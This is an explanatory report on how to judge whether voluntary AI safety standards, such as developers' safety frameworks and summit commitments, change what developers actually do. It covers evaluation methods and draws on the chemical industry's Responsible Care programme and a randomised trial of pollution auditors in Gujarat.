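# Do voluntary third-party AI safety standards change what developers do? How their effects are evaluated

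## What a voluntary standard is and what an evaluation of one must show

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements that a company may adopt but is not legally required to. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and coffee growers have adopted such standards, and in recent years AI developers have too. The developers have signed commitments at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, published policies on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities, bought certificates, and let outside assessors look at some of their work. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), several governments have relied on such arrangements for AI, with the European Union's AI Act as the clear exception.

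An evaluation of a voluntary standard has to estimate the difference between what companies did and what they would have done without the standard. This is much harder than counting the companies that sign up, because a developer that promises to test its models and then does so might have tested them anyway.

### Writing, checking and enforcing

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the strict definition of a standard from ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies: a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that sets out rules or guidelines for repeated use. Very little of what AI developers have signed would qualify. A looser definition, any written set of requirements regardless of who wrote it, fits the AI cases better. It still excludes broad principles such as fairness or accountability because, as Mueller and Yoo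 (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously*, they give a developer little guidance on how to build or use a system. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish technical standards, which cover how a product must behave or how to test it, from management standards, which cover how an organisation must run itself. AI safety commitments tend to resemble management standards, so an assessor often reads records and procedures instead of testing a product directly, as in a car crash test.

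Conformity means that a company does what the standard requires, whatever its reasons. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against criteria fixed beforehand, and certification is a written statement, usually valid for a limited time, that a company or product conforms. To be credible, both should come from a third party, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official ISO/IEC vocabulary, classifies a check by an outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control as the company checking itself. It also notes that a statement of conformity offers no legal guarantee by itself.

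A working scheme needs somebody to write the standard, somebody to check conformity and somebody to penalise failure, and these may be three different bodies. ISO/IEC calls the body that develops and maintains the rules the "scheme owner". It need not do the checking, and an accreditation body may vouch for the checker's competence. The certifier itself can only suspend or withdraw the certificate, so any heavier penalty has to come from customers, insurers, investors or the state. Roberts and Ziosi describe how a dominant buyer can change its suppliers' behaviour by demanding a certificate. They doubt that this will work as well in AI, because general-purpose models are sold into every sector and no single buyer has that much influence over developers. Governments can also write a standard into law, but it is then no longer voluntary.

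Sometimes one body does all three jobs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, unilaterally design their commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria, and revise the commitments. The clearest example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model reaches given danger thresholds. The developer writes the framework, applies it, and decides what follows from a breach, so no third party is involved unless someone outside the company checks.

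### The outcome chain

Several steps separate a company signing up to a scheme from a safer world, and the scheme can fail at any of them. The table lists the steps in this outcome chain, with one AI measure for each and another explanation that would produce the same result on that measure.

| Step | A measure in AI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A signature on a public commitment | The company wanted good publicity |
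| Conformity | A published result of a required test | The company already ran that test |
| Changed practice | A delayed release | The product was not ready |
| Safer systems | Fewer successful misuses of the model | Criminals moved to another model |
| Less harm | Fewer catastrophes | Catastrophes were rare to begin with |

Adoption of a standard can be counted, but there is less evidence about whether developers conform to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sixteen developers signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. To check conformity, an evaluator can look for the promised documents and for test results in the "system cards" that developers commonly publish with new models. But the report describes outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks as limited,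 because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists.

At the third step, a company begins to lose time or revenue by keeping its commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that several developers have delayed or restricted deployments based on internal evaluations. In 2025, several developers also applied heightened safeguards to new models because the models had triggered early-warning tests or because the developers could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. These are real changes in conduct, but they do not yet show whether the published framework caused the caution or only recorded caution that staff already had.

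The fourth step needs a measurement of the system itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for much deeper outside checks than developers now allow, cites pre-release tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed, which is good evidence that outside testing can lead to repairs. Someone could separately measure how much harder the repaired models were to misuse by recording how often skilled testers still got dangerous help from them.

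Evaluators have almost nothing to count for the last step. If no catastrophe happened before or after a standard was introduced, comparing the two periods provides very little information about its effect. Evaluators therefore have to use proxy measures, which are things they can count in place of an outcome nobody can observe directly. All the earlier steps can serve as proxies for the last one, but the earlier the step, the weaker the proxy.

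Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of signatories conform, that half of those had to make a real change in practice to do so, and that the change cuts successful misuse by 30 per cent where it happens. If the signatories are of similar size and began with similar levels of misuse, successful misuse across the whole group falls by 12 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3), although a press release could truthfully report 80 per cent conformity.

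### Why conformity does not prove effect

Environmental certification has a longer record than AI safety certification. In *Environmental Certification and the Global Environment Facility*, Blackman and Rivera (2010) name four threats to it: a weak standard, noncompliance, low participation, and adverse self-selection, in which the companies most eager to join already do what the standard requires. An audit of conformity detects only noncompliance, so a scheme could pass every audit even if its standard were weak, few companies joined, and none of them had to change anything.

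The strength of a standard depends partly on its wording. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines what OpenAI's safety framework requires of the company, as opposed to what it allows or encourages. It finds that the framework lets the chief executive override safety recommendations and does not guarantee any mitigation practice. If that reading is right, OpenAI could conform fully without mitigating any risk, so conformity with the framework would be poor evidence of safety. OpenAI could also do far more than the text requires, and a study of the wording cannot show what the company does in practice.

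A company can also conform to a standard without its having any effect, by joining a scheme or producing the required documents while leaving its practices unchanged. This is called symbolic adoption. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose their level of compliance strategically. How fully they complied depended on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. A certificate is therefore a poor proxy for practice where no customer checks what the firm actually does.

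*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that tighter rules can reduce this problem but create another. Where outsiders can hardly see what companies do or trace cause and effect, concrete and uniform rules with strong incentives push companies into real compliance. But such rigid rules suit complicated and varied problems badly, so companies may comply in earnest and still miss the goal. The argument is conceptual and concerns social and environmental standards, but it applies fairly naturally to AI. A rule that every developer must run a particular biology test is easy to check, yet a developer might follow it exactly while the real danger lies in an ability the test does not cover. A looser instruction to "assess biological risk adequately" could catch that ability, but it leaves much more room for superficial compliance.

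### The counterfactual and the selection effect

What a company would have done had the scheme not existed is the counterfactual. The effect of the scheme is then a subtraction:

effect = actual outcome − counterfactual outcome

Nobody observes the second term, so every evaluation tries to estimate it. A companion review, Blackman and Rivera's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* (2010), shows how the two most common estimates mislead.

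A common way to estimate a standard's effect is to compare a company before and after it adopts the standard, but other things may change in the same period. If coffee growers earn more after certification than before, the cause may be a higher world coffee price or good weather. The same mistake with AI would be to attribute a drop in harmful outputs to a pledge when every developer's filtering techniques improved over the same period.

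An evaluation can also compare companies that joined a standard with companies that did not. This comparison can mislead because of the selection effect, a difference between adopters and others that existed before adoption. Certified organic farms have less soil erosion than uncertified ones, but this doesn't show that certification protected the soil, because farmers who had already taken steps against erosion had the most to gain from a certificate they could get without further expense. A developer that already has a large safety team is in much the same position when offered a safety pledge.

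These faults are common. Blackman and Rivera found 37 studies of certification in farming, forestry, fishing and tourism, of which 14 constructed a reasonably credible counterfactual. Of those, 6 found some benefit and 8 found no detectable benefit. The 8 don't prove that certification fails, because small samples can miss small effects. But certifiers had by then covered more than 120 million hectares of forest despite this limited evidence, so one can infer little about a scheme's effects from its popularity.

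### Difference-in-differences, with a worked example

None of those 37 studies compared certified and uncertified producers both before and after certification. That combined comparison removes some of the error in each of the simple comparisons. Suppose one group of AI developers adopts a safety standard and another does not. An outside body calculates the average number of serious incidents per company in each group for the year before adoption and the year after. The figures are again invented.

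| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Non-adopters | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Gap between the groups | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A before-and-after comparison looks only at the adopters and credits the standard with a fall of 3. A comparison of end states looks only at the last year, finds 7 in both groups, and credits the standard with 0. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

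(10 − 7) − (9 − 7) = 3 − 2 = 1

The fall of 2 among non-adopters is an estimate of how far incidents would have fallen for everyone without the standard. By that estimate, adopters would have gone from 10 incidents a year to 8. They went to 7, so the standard prevented one incident a year per adopter.

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the scheme, adopters' incidents would have changed by the same amount as those of non-adopters. The two groups can start at different levels, so the method deals with much of the selection effect. Several years of earlier data help an evaluator check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to do so without the scheme. For instance, companies often join a scheme after a bad year. If the adopters' figure of 10 was unusually high, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

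Incident counts can also mislead when the standard requires companies to look for incidents and report them. Adopters may then record more incidents because they have become more careful, which makes the standard look less effective than it is.

### When companies copy each other

The parallel-trends assumption is about how adopters and non-adopters would have changed without the scheme, but the evaluator observes non-adopters in a world where the scheme exists. The method therefore also assumes that the scheme did not affect non-adopters. That may be roughly true among thousands of coffee farms, but it is hard to believe in frontier AI, where a handful of large developers read each other's publications and hire each other's staff.

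A spillover is a change that the standard causes in companies that did not adopt it. If half of the non-adopters' improvement in the example came from copying the adopters' new safeguards, then without the standard non-adopters would have gone from 9 incidents to 8, and adopters, on a parallel path, from 10 to 9. The true effect is then 2 fewer incidents per adopter and 1 fewer per non-adopter, but difference-in-differences would still estimate 1 and 0. The more the standard helps non-adopters, the more this method underestimates its effect.

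Spillovers can also be harmful. Perhaps the non-adopters saw their rivals slow down and rushed out products to take advantage, ending at 7 instead of the 6 they would have reached without the standard. Without it, their fall would have been 3 and the adopters would still have reached 7, so the true effect on adopters is 0. The method again gives 1, even though the scheme did harm on balance. An evaluator with only the four numbers cannot tell these cases apart.

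*Evaluating Voluntary Measures with Treatment Spillovers* examines a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme that encouraged coal power plants to sell their ash for reuse, in concrete for example, instead of dumping it. A difference-in-differences comparison found no significant difference between 127 plants whose owners had joined and 177 whose owners had not. But reuse rose overall, and plants outside the programme increased theirs more in states where many other plants had joined, as one would expect if information was passing from members to their neighbours. Such spillovers can make a programme that works look like a failure in this kind of comparison. The first companies to join had also been reusing less ash than the rest, so the companies that volunteer are not always the ones already performing best.

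Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, conclude that standard techniques do not estimate a programme's impact accurately when non-participants respond to it. Matisoff (2015) says that the usual statistical models may over-control, meaning that they adjust away the mechanisms through which a programme works. If a standard leads developers to hire safety staff, and the evaluator compares only developers with equal numbers of safety staff, the comparison misses much of the effect. By contrast, *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that poor data, doubtful credibility and self-selection have led people to overstate what voluntary programmes achieve.

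Which error is larger depends on the comparison. Before-and-after claims by a scheme's own sponsors tend to overstate its effect, particularly in a field where techniques improve every year. A finding of "no difference" between signatories and others is suspect in AI for the same reason as in the coal study. Where nearly all the leading developers have signed, evaluators cannot use difference-in-differences because no comparison group is left.

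### Other designs

A randomised trial deals with selection most directly. The evaluator uses a lottery to decide which qualified and willing companies enter the scheme, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. None of the studies that Blackman and Rivera reviewed had done this. A trial needs many participants, and a lottery among six frontier developers would leave the groups very different from each other. However, a trial can randomise part of how a scheme works instead of membership, such as how it picks and pays its auditors.

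In a matched comparison, the evaluator pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that matches it on every relevant trait that can be measured. For coffee farms, those traits might be size, the farmer's education and past conservation work. The method fails if some unmeasured trait, such as good management, leads companies both to join and to do well. Matching suits fields with hundreds of similar firms, but most frontier developers have no close match.

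In repeated scoring, an outside body publishes criteria, scores companies against them, and scores the same companies again a year or two later. This method needs no comparison group. A rise in the scores is a before-and-after result, with the weaknesses described above, and companies may also learn to publish whatever earns points. The result is more persuasive if the criteria stay fixed and unscored companies did not improve over the same period.

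Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single decision against documents and testimony, rather than estimating an average effect. Suppose a developer postpones a release by two months and credits its safety framework. A test result may have crossed a threshold in the framework and forced the delay, but the engineers may instead have been behind schedule, computing capacity may have run short, or a competitor's launch may have made the date unattractive. The evaluator looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. A press release praising the framework is weak evidence because the company would publish it in any of these cases. An internal memo citing the threshold is much stronger evidence if it was written before the decision, while the sales team was pressing to ship. If the engineering schedule had already slipped by two months before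 anyone ran the test, the framework almost certainly did not cause the delay.

Process tracing is probably the design best suited to frontier AI, because there are so few developers and they imitate one another so much. It also depends the most on the companies' cooperation, because the memos and schedules it requires are private. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers who grant such access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its findings.

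## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's safety programme after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

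The industry responded with a voluntary standard called Responsible Care. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s.

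American plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases and serious accidents to the government, whether or not their owners belong to the association. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members over many years, which is rarely possible with a voluntary standard.

### What members had to do

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified the procedures and staff companies should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

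At first, nobody outside the industry checked whether companies followed the codes. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

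Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe an outside test of whether members kept their commitments. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

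In 2002 the association decided to make third-party certification compulsory. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audit and must renew their certificate every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that accredited outside firms audit a member's headquarters and facilities. The auditors check that the company has a working management system for setting and pursuing goals, but certification does not require any particular level of emissions.

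### Whether members cut emissions faster

King and Lenox published the first large statistical test of the programme in 2000. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the government's Toxic Release Inventory. Only 130 to 160 of the firms were members at any time, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The inventory includes both arsenic and food colouring, so raw tonnage would have been a poor outcome measure. King and Lenox instead weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that must be reported as an emergency if accidentally released. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each facility's expected emissions, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by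 how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved on this score more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test, however, relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They reasonably conclude that the evidence against a benefit is stronger than the evidence for harm.

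They also compared the years before and after the programme began, making this part of the study a difference-in-differences. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half over the decade, and a before-and-after comparison would have let the association take credit for this. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. The association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

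King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps because it drew outside attention to companies that had not joined. If this spillover occurred, their comparison of members with non-members understates the programme's benefit, but their data are not enough to show whether it did.

### Correcting for who joined

Before joining, members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. This selection effect could make the programme look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, or better than it was if they were already planning to clean up.

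Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a company's pollution only by affecting whether it joins. If companies that such a factor pushes towards membership pollute more or less than the rest, the difference should come from membership itself.

One of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's instruments relies on companies joining as a whole while pollution is measured plant by plant. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of their paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, membership costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, so it becomes more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Another instrument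 is whether a firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when it would have joined for lobbying and other services.

Both instruments depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The Dow example fails if engineers in Louisiana copy what their colleagues learned in New Jersey. Early membership fails if long-standing members' pollution followed a different trend for some other reason the study did not measure.

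The published study covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

The exact figure is uncertain because the estimated harm depends a good deal on the sample and the method. The earlier draft, which used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, found no statistically significant average effect, with estimates ranging from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Members' plants looked about 20 per cent worse in a plain comparison, but only 3 to 5 per cent worse after correcting for selection. But neither version found that members' plants cut pollution by more on average. Together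 with King and Lenox's results, this makes a fairly strong case that the self-policed programme did not reduce members' emissions.

### The accident study

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result on safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

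In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants tended to be larger and more hazardous, so the study again used an instrument, this time the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to install controls anyway, so Responsible Care's pollution code added little to their costs, and joining brought good publicity. The share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does not prevent falls or burst tanks.

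The table gives the estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | With the programme | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches related to the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

The 69 per cent reduction in the top line and the result in the second line are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The result for fatal accidents is not significant.

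These estimates are doubtful. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet the estimates imply that without the programme they would have been more frequent than all serious accidents together, which is impossible. The two rows come from separate models, at least one of which must be far off. A reduction of 2.99 per 100 plants also implies that the programme prevented about 237 accidents at members' plants, when only 304 occurred in the whole sample. Matching members' plants with similar plants of non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. This is more believable, and would still mean that the programme prevented over a quarter of members' accidents, but matching cannot correct for traits that nobody measured.

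A later attempt to reproduce the result adds to the doubt. In *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, an appendix to a later study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) applied a similar model to other years. They found no significant effect for 1995–2004 or for 1995–2010 as a whole, and a reduction significant only at the 10 per cent level for 2005–2010. In their sample, firms with a high share of hazardous pollutants were also less likely to join in the earlier period, which contradicts both the original study's finding and the reasoning behind its instrument. The same economists suggested in their 2014 paper that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that non-members later caught up. The accident benefit is best treated as plausible but much less secure than the finding on emissions.

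### Why one programme might do both

The most common explanation for the pollution result is free riding, in which a company enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Here the benefit is the industry's reputation, which improves if most companies clean up, whether or not a particular company does. Barnett and King found evidence of this shared reputation in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. The harm that one chemical firm's accident did to other firms increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up Responsible Care. The programme thus seems to have protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents, which it could do without making any of them cleaner.

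Free riding could explain why members did not improve, since they ran little risk of being caught while nobody checked. But it does not explain why they would pollute more than they would have outside the programme. For that to happen, membership would have to reduce the pressure on a company. King and Lenox describe two ways this could happen. Outsiders find it harder to identify bad performers when good ones belong to the same programme, and a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. This would also explain why dirtier firms were more likely to join.

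Neither account predicts fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that companies bear more of the cost of accidents than of many toxic releases. An explosion destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Many toxic releases cost the company little, while cutting them can require new equipment or a redesigned process. A programme with no penalties might therefore get companies to prevent accidents when doing so saves them money, but not to make expensive cuts in toxic releases.

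Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies needed a programme to do something already in their interest because senior managers overlook safety. Responsible Care made chief executives sign an annual report, required plants to audit their own safety, and brought executives together at regional meetings where leading firms could press those that lagged behind. This explanation is plausible and fits both results. But the study did not measure executives' attention, and if the reduction in accidents is smaller than estimated, or absent, there is less to explain.

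Responsible Care would have looked useless or harmful to an evaluator who measured only emissions, but an evaluator who measured only accidents might have recommended it to other industries. A US national commission recommended a similar programme for offshore drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill. It is safest for evaluators to choose a separate outcome for each thing a standard is supposed to change, before seeing any results, and to note who is harmed when that outcome is bad. If companies respond more to harms that fall on themselves, a voluntary AI standard should do more to stop thieves from stealing a developer's models than to stop customers from using them against other people.

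Whether members look safer also depends on the unit of measurement. The American Chemistry Council says that, as of 2024, its members' employee safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. That figure is based on employee injuries, while the economists counted serious accidents per plant and found that members did worse in the raw data. Both can be true, because a large plant can have more accidents than a small one and still be safer for each worker. Neither raw comparison shows what effect the programme had.

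### What changed after certification

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can expose or punish companies that do not perform. The 2005 certification rule introduced such outsiders, and two studies compared members with non-members before and after that year to test whether the rule helped.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically significant average effect on emissions among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Their preliminary 2013 draft had reported that members' emissions fell. Khanna and Vidovic cited that draft in a 2014 paper with Li as evidence that certification can overcome some weaknesses of self-regulation, but the published analysis does not support that claim.

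Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either, using 1,136 facilities over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, which makes this result less informative. Their 2014 version had a larger sample but contained only 150 accidents in sixteen years, 55 of them at members' facilities. That version's main estimate is compatible with certification having cut members' accidents by about half or raised them by about three-quarters. The association also refused to tell the researchers which firms were members from 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that firms belonging in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout.

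Timing may hide some of the effect, because members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any improvements they made in preparation would count as part of the "before" period. Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the accident result. They suggest that safety already pays for every company, so an auditor adds no further pressure. That cannot explain the emissions result, because companies had only a weak private incentive to cut emissions and an outside check had the most room to help.

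A likelier reason in that case is that the auditors checked management systems, and a company can have a good system for setting targets but still set modest ones. Government rules had also expanded to cover more of Responsible Care's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. By the time the auditors arrived, the law required non-members to do much of what members had once volunteered to do, so even perfect conformity might have made little difference between the two groups.

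## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomised trial of auditor independence

Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems rather than pollution itself, but an audit can also fail because the auditor reports false results to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They used a lottery to decide which factories could continue choosing and paying their own auditors.

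### The old audit system

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

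The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Polluting plants risked closure, and in the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once.

Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, so a firm known for leniency could expect more work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

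### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audits. A lottery put 233 plants under a new audit system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers drew an auditor at random |
| Fee | The plant negotiated and paid it | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
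| Repeat checks | None | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew they might be checked but not when. In the first year, they faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, the researchers scored each audit firm by the average gap between its readings and the colleges'. The more accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

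Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old system. Auditors there did not expect these checks, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions.

### How repeat checks exposed false reports

The clearest evidence concerns fine particles from factory boilers, which were legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

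A cluster of readings just below a limit can arise without false reporting, if plants clean up only as much as the law demands or if officials set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. But then the colleges would have found the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some of them were probably writing down a safe number without measuring properly.

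Plants could also have cheated without the auditor's help. They knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters or turn down their boilers that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. Advance notice may explain part of the gap, but not the missing clean plants. The gap also shrank under the new system, even though auditors still arranged their visits in advance.

The next table gives the percentage of readings for eight air and water pollutants that were within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

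| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5 | 55.7 | 28.8 |
| New system | 66.9 | 61.5 | 5.4 |

Auditors falsely reported 28.8 per cent of readings as compliant under the old system and 5.4 per cent under the new one, a reduction of about 80 per cent. The old-system figure may not be exact for all plants, because the researchers gave priority to rechecking plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For fine particles, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 per cent.

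Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The firms evidently knew how to report high readings and did so more often when their income no longer depended on the plant.

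### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

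This result is less secure than the one on false reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely high readings at old-system plants also enlarge the estimate, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reason not to cap the readings, since the plants with the extreme ones had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

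The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not significant. Pollution fell with little change in compliance because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which started far above the limit. An evaluation that counted only compliant plants would therefore have missed most of the benefit. The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit.

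The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly by reducing the harm from pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which change mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. The trial therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed or whether any part would work alone.

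Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If the colleges checked them but plants still hired their own auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. A randomly chosen auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them. This economic reasoning is plausible, but it is not a result of the experiment.

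Pay for accuracy began a year into the new system, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. There was no such jump under the old system. The money probably helped, but at the same time the researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings had scored and drew new assignments, and either could have contributed to the jump.

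A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the choice of auditor alone. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities where mayors chose the local budget's auditors until a 2011 law required a random draw instead. The rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, which let Vannutelli compare early switchers with late ones using difference-in-differences. The switch raised net budget surpluses by 8 per cent and debt repayments by 9 per cent.

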